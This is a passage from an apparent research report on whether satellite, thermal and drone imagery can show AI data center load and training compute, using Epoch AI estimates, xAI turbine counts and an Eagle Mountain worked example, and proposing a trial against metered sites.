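Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI compared six estimates for each building at Stargate Abilene, drawn from sources such as company reports, chip counts and cooling equipment. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW. The range is wider for xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives Epoch AI's estimates as about 200 to 500 MW and the published capacity as 300 MW. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst who watched only the towers' plumes would miss part of its heat.

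### Why turning fans show false colors

All these figures are capacities. The fans are there whether or not the servers are running, but a single sharp image can sometimes show that the fans are turning.

Many high-resolution satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, because each color has its own row of detectors and the rows pass over the same spot one after another. Krauß (2014), in *Exploiting Satellite Focal Plane Geometry for Automatic Extraction of Traffic Flow*, used the delay to find moving vehicles, which appear in a different place in each color.

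The satellite records each color at a different moment, and a spinning fan's blades move in between. If a pale blade covers part of a pixel when the satellite records red but not when it records blue, the pixel gets a reddish tint. A fan that isn't spinning shows no false color because it looks the same in every band.

The table applies Krauß's delays to a fan with six identical blades that turns 600 times a minute.

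| Satellite and bands | Delay | Rotation between the bands | Step in speed that gives the same blade positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldView-2, blue and green | 0.008 s | 0.08 turns | 1,250 turns a minute |
| Pléiades, color and black-and-white | About 0.16 s | 1.6 turns | 63 turns a minute |
| WorldView-2, yellow and red | 0.324 s | 3.2 turns | 31 turns a minute |

The last column shows why false color is a poor measure of speed. A six-bladed fan looks the same after every sixth of a turn. With a delay of 0.324 seconds, a fan at 600 turns a minute would look the same as one at 631 or 569. At about 617 turns a minute, each blade would move into another's place, and the fan would look still. The shortest delay avoids this problem, but an analyst would have to see individual blades to use it. WorldView-2's color pixels are too coarse for that. They are 2 meters across, so a fan 1 meter wide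 covers about a fifth of one.

The effect requires much sharper images for chiller fans than for traffic, because a fan's blades stay within a single 3-meter PlanetScope pixel. *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024) describes a "rainbow" behind fast vehicles in PlanetScope images and calculates that a vehicle moving at 15 meters per second shifts by about four pixels between the green and blue bands.

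No one appears to have published a test of how often false color correctly identifies a running fan. Krauß's results for traffic suggest caution. In a WorldView-2 image of Munich, an automatic method found 51% of the moving vehicles that people had marked by hand, and 43% of its detections matched no marked vehicle, though some of these were real vehicles that people had missed. The method failed to detect vehicles with too little contrast against the road. Dark blades above a dark opening could be just as hard to detect, so a fan without false color may still be turning.

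### What the number of turning fans says about load

Epoch AI uses this sign at two of Meta's sites. In its *Meta Eagle Mountain*, a satellite image shows cars parked at the entrances and false color on many fans. Epoch AI calls this strong evidence that two buildings are operating, and lists 133 MW of IT power. In *Meta Huntsville*, only a few fans on the first building show false color, and construction equipment and unfinished ground remain around the second. Epoch AI still lists 0 MW there. Technicians test cooling equipment before a building opens, so a few turning fans are weak evidence that the servers are on.

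The 133 MW at Eagle Mountain is a capacity, and the fans don't show how much of it was in use. A fan's electricity use rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so running every fan at half speed moves as much air as running half of them at full speed but takes only a quarter of the electricity. An operator with variable-speed fans therefore has good reason to keep them all turning slowly at part load, and the image could look the same at 50% load as at 100%.

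If only a few fans are turning, the count can set an upper limit on load, provided the image would have shown any others that were turning. The limit depends on the weather. If a dry cooler's coolant is at 60 °C, it is 20 °C warmer than the air on a 40 °C day and 60 °C warmer on a 0 °C day. Each fan can therefore remove roughly three times as much heat on the colder day, so a third of the fans could handle the full load.

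The count is more useful where the operator switches whole chillers on and off. *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* (2026) models a cooling system in which the number of active chillers changes with the servers' load. If each chiller runs near a fixed output, the share running, corrected for weather, gives a rough estimate of that load.

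A single image could still show the system at an unusual moment. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) simulates cooling that starts when the temperature passes an upper limit and stops when it falls to a lower one, either all at once or in stages. Under such controls, some fans may be off even though the servers' load hasn't changed. Averaging several images would reduce this error, but the analyst would need to know how the controls work to convert the average to megawatts.

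Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats visible steam from cooling towers as clear evidence that two buildings are operating. As with power plants, the absence of a plume in warm, dry weather is little evidence that the towers are off.

### An air-cooled example

Air-cooled equipment evaporates no water, so the formula for cooling water also works here, with the flow and specific heat of air instead. For a data center that rejects 150 MW and warms the air by 15 °C:

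Airflow = 150,000,000 / (1,006 × 15) ≈ 10,000 kilograms per second

The site has to move about 9,000 cubic meters of warm air a second. If each fan moves 6 cubic meters a second, the site needs 1,500 fans. That is about 63 chillers of the type Epoch AI identified at Abilene, which have 24 fans each.

An analyst who measured the 15 °C perfectly would still not know the load, because the operator can change the airflow:

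| Heat rejected | Airflow, relative to the example | Rise in air temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | 100% | 15 °C |
| 150 MW | 60% | 25 °C |
| 75 MW | 100% | 7.5 °C |
| 75 MW | 50% | 15 °C |

Weather can change the airflow while the load stays the same. Controls typically run the fans faster on a hot afternoon than on a cool night. The same 150 MW might warm the air by 15 °C in the afternoon and 25 °C at night, and an analyst who relied on temperature alone would think the load had risen by two thirds.

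*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates thermal detection of working data centers as highly feasible within a year. It suggests checking for a steady temperature, since these data centers may stay within a narrow range all day because their chips run constantly. That is doubtful for air-cooled equipment, because its exhaust temperature rises and falls with the outside air temperature, and the difference between them changes with fan speed.

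Satellite sensors add their own errors because they detect the fan blades, grilles and pipes rather than the warm air. An air-cooled chiller is typically about 2.3 meters wide, so it fills at most two thirds of the width of a 3.5-meter pixel. If the fans run at constant speed and the chiller's surface warms as much as the air, a fall from full load to 80% would cool the surface by 3 °C and the pixel by about 2 °C. A 2 °C change is roughly the smallest that SatVu's HotSat-1 could distinguish.

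### The Rockdale image

On 16 December 2025, SatVu released a 3.5-meter thermal image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) claimed that heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active. It also said the image showed activity in near real time.

The image was probably at least two years old. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that HotSat-1 most likely took it in 2023, before failing that December. The article also suggests that the site is Riot Platforms' 700 MW mine. SatVu did not confirm this, and it gave no load estimate or meter readings for comparison.

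The dormant areas of the mine may have been off for an afternoon or for months. A date would help a reader interpret them, because Texas miners often cut their consumption when electricity is scarce. *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets* (2024) found a correlation of −0.40 between large mines' daytime load and temperature in summer, compared with +0.89 for the Texas grid as a whole.

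SatVu's claim about transformers is physically reasonable, but their load is also hard to infer from their temperature. An energized transformer gives off some heat even when it supplies no load. The rest of its heat rises with the square of the current, so at half load that part is about a quarter of its full-load value. A large transformer takes hours to warm or cool, and many have their own cooling fans. A warm transformer may be lightly loaded, or may have been heavily loaded earlier in the day.

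SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) went further, claiming that the company's images can show when a site starts operating, often days or weeks before a public announcement, and can be used to test an operator's claims about capacity. It also promised round-the-clock monitoring in any weather, but clouds block thermal infrared, and SatVu had no working satellite in orbit in January 2026. The company's first HotSat-2 images, released that May, included no data centers.

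There appears to be no published comparison of thermal images with a data center's metered load. Researchers could make one at a bitcoin mine, since miners change their load by large amounts and meter it. For AI data centers, *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* notes that even time-matched measurements of cooling power are rarely public.

### Thermal images from drones

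Drones fly close enough to show individual fan decks, and their images have been a reasonable guide to whether a site is running. SynMax has published three cases.

| Site | What the thermal images showed | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas, units 1 and 2 | All coolers warm | The builder said the site had opened in September 2025 |
| Vineland, New Jersey, unit 1, 9 March 2026 | All coolers cold | An industry database listed the unit as operating since October 2025 |
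| Helios, Texas, unit 1, 31 July 2026 | Fan decks hot | The operator reported a start in early July, but the database listed 30 November |

SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) concludes that the 50 MW unit at Vineland had no power. Its coolers were uniformly cold, which is good evidence against a heavy load, though a handful of servers might not have warmed them noticeably. The same database listed a second unit as operating, but an ordinary photograph was enough to show that it was still a steel frame.

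The Helios case has better support, because the operator's account agrees with the images described in SynMax's *Drone Imagery Confirms Helios 1 DC01 at Afton Is Operational* (2026). However, July sun can also heat metal, and no other unit on the campus was far enough along to provide idle coolers for comparison.

SynMax overstates what cooler temperatures show at Abilene. It treats warm coolers as definitive proof of AI computation and cold ones as a sign that the servers are idle or off, but idle servers that are switched on also give off heat. *Dynamic Stability Assessment of Grid-Connected Data Centers Powered by Small Modular Reactors* assumes that idle servers draw half of their maximum power. Idle AI servers may draw a smaller share, but their coolers could still look warm. SynMax also gives no estimate of load in megawatts.

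### Gas turbines at xAI's sites

Thermal images have been most convincing for gas turbines, whose exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the surroundings. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned flights over xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Ordinary aerial photographs showed 35 turbines, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*, but could not show how many were running.

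A photographer with a handheld thermal camera then found that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. The programmer and blogger Willison noted that the mayor of Memphis had said only 15 were in use. Leftover heat from turbines that had recently stopped is unlikely to explain the other 18.

Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, repeated the exercise with a drone in late January 2026 at the Southaven, Mississippi, plant that supplies Colossus 2. Its article *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of 27 turbines were running. Gillies's *Inside the reporting* says three experts reviewed the images for the reporter before the count was published. Public records showed that at least 18 of the turbines had run since November. The two figures are compatible because the drone recorded one moment and the records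 covered about three months.

Counting the hot turbines gives an upper limit on the plant's power output. The Senate EPW Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* gives the Southaven array's capacity as nearly 500 MW. If 27 equal turbines made up that total, the 15 that were running could have generated at most about 280 MW. They may have generated much less, because a hot exhaust stack shows that a turbine is on but not how hard it is running.

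Turbine output is also a poor guide to a data center's load once the site has other sources of power. The Memphis turbines powered the first phase of Colossus before its new grid connection. By 1 May 2025, the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had 150 MW of batteries, according to Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). An analyst who saw the turbines go cold after that date could have wrongly concluded that the data center had shut down.

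### Can ordinary images show operation?

The Federation of American Scientists report argues that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction than operation. Its main example is the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not appear to be nearing completion until around August. A finished site changes much less. According to the report, the remaining signs of activity are likely to be mostly vehicles, which show only that staff are probably present. New high-resolution images also cost hundreds to thousands of dollars each.

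Epoch AI's fan evidence weakens this argument, because false color on many fans is a direct sign that cooling equipment is running. Parked cars are weaker evidence, since they may belong to construction workers or maintenance crews. An analyst who can afford a sharp image taken on a clear day therefore has a fair chance of confirming that a large air-cooled site has started up.

The federation's view is more accurate for load. It points out in its report that analysts can count cooling towers but can't determine their fan speed, so the results approximate capacity rather than actual energy use. False color doesn't solve that problem. Thermal images, which the federation leaves to future research, would show the equipment's temperature but not the airflow. To estimate megawatts from either kind of image, an analyst would need the fans' speed and the site's control settings, or enough metered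 data from the same site to calibrate the estimate.

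## Judging whether a data center ran at full load for a whole training run

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model at a named data center over 90 days, using a stated number of operations. To check this from outside, an analyst would have to show that the site stayed near full load throughout, then convert that load into operations.

The first step has no tested method, so the calculations below assume the same accuracy as the earlier 90-day example, in which 20 images gave the average load with a total error of 0.11. Even with that accuracy, "near full load" would be hard to prove, because the analyst would need an estimate of about 0.98 to be 95% confident that the average was above 0.80.

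### How long runs last and how steadily they draw power

In a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a member of Epoch AI wrote that recent large runs, such as Meta's Llama 3, often took up to 90 days. Runs have probably become longer since then, as Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate, a run length of 90 days would grow to about 176 in two years. Epoch AI also estimates that a run longer than about nine months is a poor use of money, because a developer who started later could use better chips and training methods. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that limit around 2027.

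A training run repeats the same step many times. In each step, the chips compute, then exchange results over the network, and the exchange takes less power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates this as a cycle of about one second. Power stays near its peak for 55 to 80% of the cycle and falls by about 30% for the rest, so average power is about 90% of the peak.

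Slower changes come on top of this cycle. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one faulty component slows the whole run. Overheating chips and congested network links can cut the speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over a day shift it by another 1 to 2%. Short slowdowns would hardly affect a 90-day average, so a training run that uses a whole site should look like a steady, nearly full load from outside. That expectation comes from a model, though, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility.

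A data center doing other work might look the same as one training a model. In the simulation, inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests) averages only half of peak power. With the simulation's constant overhead included, a facility would run at about 61% of its maximum during inference and 92% during training. That 31-point gap would be large enough to detect in the 90-day example, but the researchers chose the inference level.

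A busy operator could run well above that level. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarizes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. An operator with more requests than its chips can handle has good reason to keep every chip working. Research experiments can also fill a site, but they tend to leave more idle time between jobs.

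### From load to operations

The number of operations in a run is

C = H × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × t × b × m × s

H is the site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, and 1.979 × 10¹⁵ is the peak number of 8-bit operations per second for one H100. The run lasts t seconds. The chips are busy for a share b of that time and achieve a compute utilization of m while busy. The last factor, s, is the share of the site's work that belongs to the run. Knowing the site's load helps estimate only b among these six factors.

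Epoch AI estimates how many chips a data center has by dividing its IT power by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the rest of the server and the network. For servers not made by Nvidia, it takes this to be 1.74 times the power of the chip itself. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it infers the type from what the company was buying a quarter earlier.

The chip type makes a large difference. For Meta's Eagle Mountain site in Utah, Epoch AI lists 151,000 H100-equivalents and 133 MW of IT power, or 881 watts per H100-equivalent. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,220 watts when multiplied by the same allowance of 1.74. The estimate must therefore be based on newer, more efficient chips. If the site used H100s instead, 133 MW would support only about 109,000.

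**Busy time.** Load isn't proportional to work, because servers draw power while they wait. If idle servers draw a fraction f of the maximum, a utilization of u means that the chips are busy for a share of the time equal to

b = (u − f)/(1 − f)

At a utilization of 0.75, the chips are busy 69% of the time if f is 0.2, but only 50% if f is 0.5. The conversion also enlarges any error in utilization. With f at 0.5, an error of 0.11 becomes an error of 0.22 in busy time.

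*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes compute utilization of 15 to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. It assumes lower utilization for reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training rewards good results. The main text gives 5 to 20% for this stage and the appendix gives 1 to 10%, so the figure is very uncertain. A site could draw high power during both stages while performing quite different numbers of operations.

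The utilization percentage also depends on the number format. Epoch AI bases its capacity figures on 8-bit peak speed because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. Denain and Wu assume 16-bit numbers unless the developer says otherwise. An H100's peak speed is half as high with 16-bit numbers, so applying a 16-bit utilization to an 8-bit peak overestimates the number of operations by a factor of two.

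Even with a perfect analysis of a site, Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know who uses it or how much of it they use, because companies that rent computing capacity often keep the arrangement secret.

### Eagle Mountain for 90 days

The following example assumes that one training run was the only workload at the Eagle Mountain site. The figure for facility power includes the overhead factor of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for very large operators.

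| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Facility power at full load | 160 MW |
| IT power | 133 MW |
| Computing capacity | 151,000 H100-equivalents |
| Peak speed | 3.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Ceiling for 90 days, at peak speed throughout | 2.3 × 10²⁷ operations |
| At 35% compute utilization | 8.1 × 10²⁶ operations |
| At 15% compute utilization | 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations |

These figures assume that capacity stayed the same, but developers can add chips during a run. If the site had grown steadily from 100,000 to 151,000 H100-equivalents over the 90 days, all the totals would be 17% lower.

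If the analyst estimates the average load at 0.90 and idle servers draw a fifth of maximum power, the chips were busy about 88% of the time. Each range below should contain the true value about 80% of the time. The compute utilization of 23% is the geometric midpoint of Denain and Wu's range, since the uncertainty is a multiplying factor.

| Quantity | Estimate | 80% range | Effect on the number of operations |
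|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, H100-equivalents | 151,000 | 108,000 to 211,000 | Factor of 1.4 |
| Average load | 0.90 | 0.76 to 1.00 | Factor of about 1.2 |
| Compute utilization | 23% | 15 to 35% | Factor of 1.5 |

If the three errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 1.8. The estimate is 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations, with a range of roughly 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 8.3 × 10²⁶. The capacity range comes from Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, so it may not fully cover mistakes about the type of chip.

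Load contributes the least of the three to the combined factor, which would fall only from 1.77 to 1.72 if the analyst knew the average utilization exactly. Metering the site's energy use in megawatt-hours would help more, because the analyst could multiply the energy by the chips' operations per joule without estimating capacity. If the analyst also knew the type of chip, the factor would fall to about 1.5, nearly all of it from compute utilization.

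Uncertainty about how much of the site's computing went to the training run can matter more than all of these errors. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, also Chinese, over slightly later periods. The rest went to work such as experiments, generating training data and training models that were never released. These are company-wide figures, so a single site could still be devoted to one run. But if the final run took only a tenth of the work at Eagle Mountain, it would have used about 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations, even though the site would have looked just as busy.

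### Four claims an operator might make

| Claim | What would contradict it | Could an outsider do this now? |
|---|---|---|
| The site was idle | Running fans or hot coolers in repeated images | Yes, if "idle" means switched off |
| It ran at half load | An average load well above 0.5 | Only if the operator says which buildings were off |
| It served users and did no training | The rapid power cycle of training | No, this requires a meter at the site |
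| The run used a stated amount of compute | A stated amount above the site's ceiling | Only if the figure is much too high |

If the operator says the site was switched off, one sharp image with false color on many fans is good evidence against it. Twenty such images from random hours would limit any time switched off to about 14% of the period. If the operator instead means that the servers were on but had no work, contradicting the claim requires an estimate of load, because idle servers also give off heat.

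A claim that a data center campus ran at half load is easiest to test if one building was running and another was idle. SatVu says its thermal images can show when only part of a campus that an operator calls operational is drawing power. That capability is untested but physically plausible, because hot coolers beside the running building would contrast clearly with cold ones beside the idle building. There would be no such contrast if both Eagle Mountain buildings ran at half load.

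Assuming the same accuracy as in the 90-day example, a load estimate of 0.90 would be enough to reject a claim that the data center ran at half load, or even at 0.60. It would not be enough to reject a claim of 80 MW, which is 60% of the estimated 133 MW capacity. The analyst would estimate a draw of 120 MW, but the capacity estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4. If the site really drew 80 MW, errors in capacity and load would produce an estimate of 120 MW or more about 8% of the time. An operator's claim is therefore harder to contradict if it is given in megawatts rather than as a percentage.

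#### Training or serving users

Heat can't show whether a site was training a model or serving users. The clearest difference is that a training run's power rises and falls in a one-second cycle, but the cooling system smooths this out. At Eagle Mountain, a 30% drop in IT power for a third of a second would reduce the heat by about 13 megajoules. In a cooling loop with 1,000 cubic meters of water, this would change the temperature by about 0.003 °C, far too little for a thermal satellite to detect.

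An electricity meter could detect the cycle. Kimpson and colleagues developed a program that tracks it as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations where operators did not try to hide, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, and misclassified inference as training 1% of the time. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Someone would have to install it on site, but it could be clamped around a cable where power enters the facility. The verifier would therefore not need access to the chips.

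Real facilities may be harder to classify. The researchers warn that other loads with a similar rhythm would also set off the program. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that power alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling. It found no published study that gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power. The 1% rate in the later simulations partly fills that gap, but it covers only the kind of inference simulated.

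The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. Denain and Wu note that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to generate many answers to learn from. A site could therefore spend weeks on work that resembles serving users but is part of a training run.

#### A stated amount of compute

An analyst can use capacity alone to rule out a figure that is far too high. A claim of 5 × 10²⁷ operations from 90 days at Eagle Mountain would exceed the ceiling even if the site had 1.4 times its estimated capacity. A claim of 2 × 10²⁷ over the same period would be below the ceiling but would require a compute utilization of 86%. It would still require 61% with 1.4 times the capacity, so an analyst could call it implausible.

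This works only if the developer says the whole run took place at the site. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both trained across several clusters. For runs like these, an analyst would have to know every site involved and add up their ceilings.

A regulator would usually worry more about a developer reporting too little compute than too much, because rules often apply only above a certain amount. Suppose a training run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer reported 10²⁶. Images showing the site at full load would be consistent with both numbers, because the other four-fifths of the computing could have been for experiments or inference.

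A low average load also does not rule out a large run. At 35% compute utilization, Eagle Mountain could complete 10²⁶ operations in 11 days, so an outsider could miss the run if a 90-day period included a two-week gap between clear images. A run of 10²⁸ operations would take the same site about three years, so an analyst could rule that out from the site's size without estimating its load.

An operator may also reduce the signals that are visible from outside, so a missing signal is weaker evidence than one that is present.

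### What verification proposals expect from remote sensing

Researchers who propose international agreements on AI mostly want to use satellites to find data centers, and few expect satellites to measure what a known site is doing. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call infrared imaging particularly promising for detecting concealed data centers, because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat. They discuss estimates of computation under a separate method, energy monitoring. They argue that a verifier who can measure the energy reaching a data center should be able to convert that measurement into a reasonable approximation of the operations completed.

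The Eagle Mountain example supports only part of that argument. An analyst who knew the site's metered energy and chip type could estimate its total operations to within a factor of about 1.5, but not how many belonged to a single run. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations and that converting energy to operations needs more research.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for data centers. For known sites, they suggest *compute accounting*, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors rerun some of the listed work to check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden training run. An outside estimate of load could help expose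 missing entries. If the register listed enough work to keep the chips busy 40% of the time but the site averaged 90% of full load, the operator would need to explain the difference. However, the estimate could not expose false descriptions of the work if the register listed a full schedule, because the load would match either way.

The 2025 proposals give satellites a similar role. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, will probably help identify hidden sites, especially if inspectors then visit the suspected sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes using remote sensing to confirm declared facilities without ground access. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the most explicit about the limits.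 It says a country acting alone can learn the broad shape of another's investments in computing and power, but that the methods available to it are of limited use for checking rules about what the computers do.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals, six of which include satellite surveillance and five of which include monitoring of power consumption. The review lists both as ways to find hidden capacity. To check what known sites are doing, the proposals rely on methods such as inspectors, cameras and measurements at the chips.

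Satellites may not even find every site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, each site would draw only about 5 MW.

#### Heim and Pilz's doubts

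In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, questioned how useful satellite images are for tracking its spread. According to a Federation of American Scientists report on data center imagery, they considered it difficult to determine the number and type of chips or the power consumption from an image.

The federation replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's later work supports this for the number of chips, because an estimate of a site's IT power limits how many it can hold. But Heim and Pilz were right that images don't show the type of chips. Epoch AI takes the type from company statements or infers it from sales.

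Their doubt about power consumption is also still justified, because cooling units show a data center's capacity rather than its load. The federation agrees and describes ordinary satellite images as poorly suited to showing what the chips are computing.

### A trial with metered sites

Researchers could measure how accurately images reveal load by comparing image-based estimates with meter readings at cooperating data centers. A useful trial would need more than one site, because each site has its own bias that averaging more images can't remove. Ten sites would be enough to estimate the typical size of that bias to within about 24%, and twenty to within about 16%. Averaging 40 images of each site would reduce a random error of 0.20 per image to about 0.03, small enough not to obscure the site's bias.

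The sites should include air-cooled chillers, dry coolers and evaporative towers, in hot and cool climates. Each operator would record facility power and IT power every minute, along with fan speeds and outdoor temperature. The researchers would order high-resolution thermal images by day and night, and visible images by day to look for turning fans. A warehouse near each site would serve as a control for weather and sunlight.

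Operators would also have to vary the load on purpose. If every site ran between 0.85 and 0.95 of full load, an analyst could always answer 0.90 and be within 0.05 without looking at an image. Operators could prevent this by holding each site at several levels between 0.3 and 1.0, in random order, for a day or two each. Bitcoin mines could provide some of the data cheaply, but AI data centers have different cooling systems and would need their own tests.

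The analysts should not see the meter readings until they have submitted their estimates. For the main result, they would develop the method at some sites and test it at others, as the Climate TRACE team did with power plants. In a second test, they would receive half of the meter readings from a site and estimate the rest. The difference between the two results would show how much more accurate an outsider's estimates become when an operator agrees to a short calibration period.

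The team should decide in advance the largest total error it will accept. Telling an average load of 0.90 from 0.60 with 95% confidence requires an error of no more than about 0.15, and telling 0.90 from 0.80 requires no more than about 0.05. If the error at new sites were 0.25, analysts could still use the images to see whether a site was running, but not to check a claim of half load.

If thermal images cost about as much as sharp visible ones, say $500 to $3,000 each, 400 of them would cost $200,000 to $1.2 million, which is substantial but manageable. Persuading operators to share their meter readings and give up computing time would probably be harder.

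At the AI sites, the same trial could test the remaining steps of the estimate if operators recorded which hours went to training, inference and experiments, and what compute utilization each achieved. A fast meter where power enters the site would show whether Kimpson and colleagues' program works outside a simulation. The records would also show how much operations per megawatt-hour vary between kinds of work. This variation causes a larger error in the Eagle Mountain estimate than the load does.
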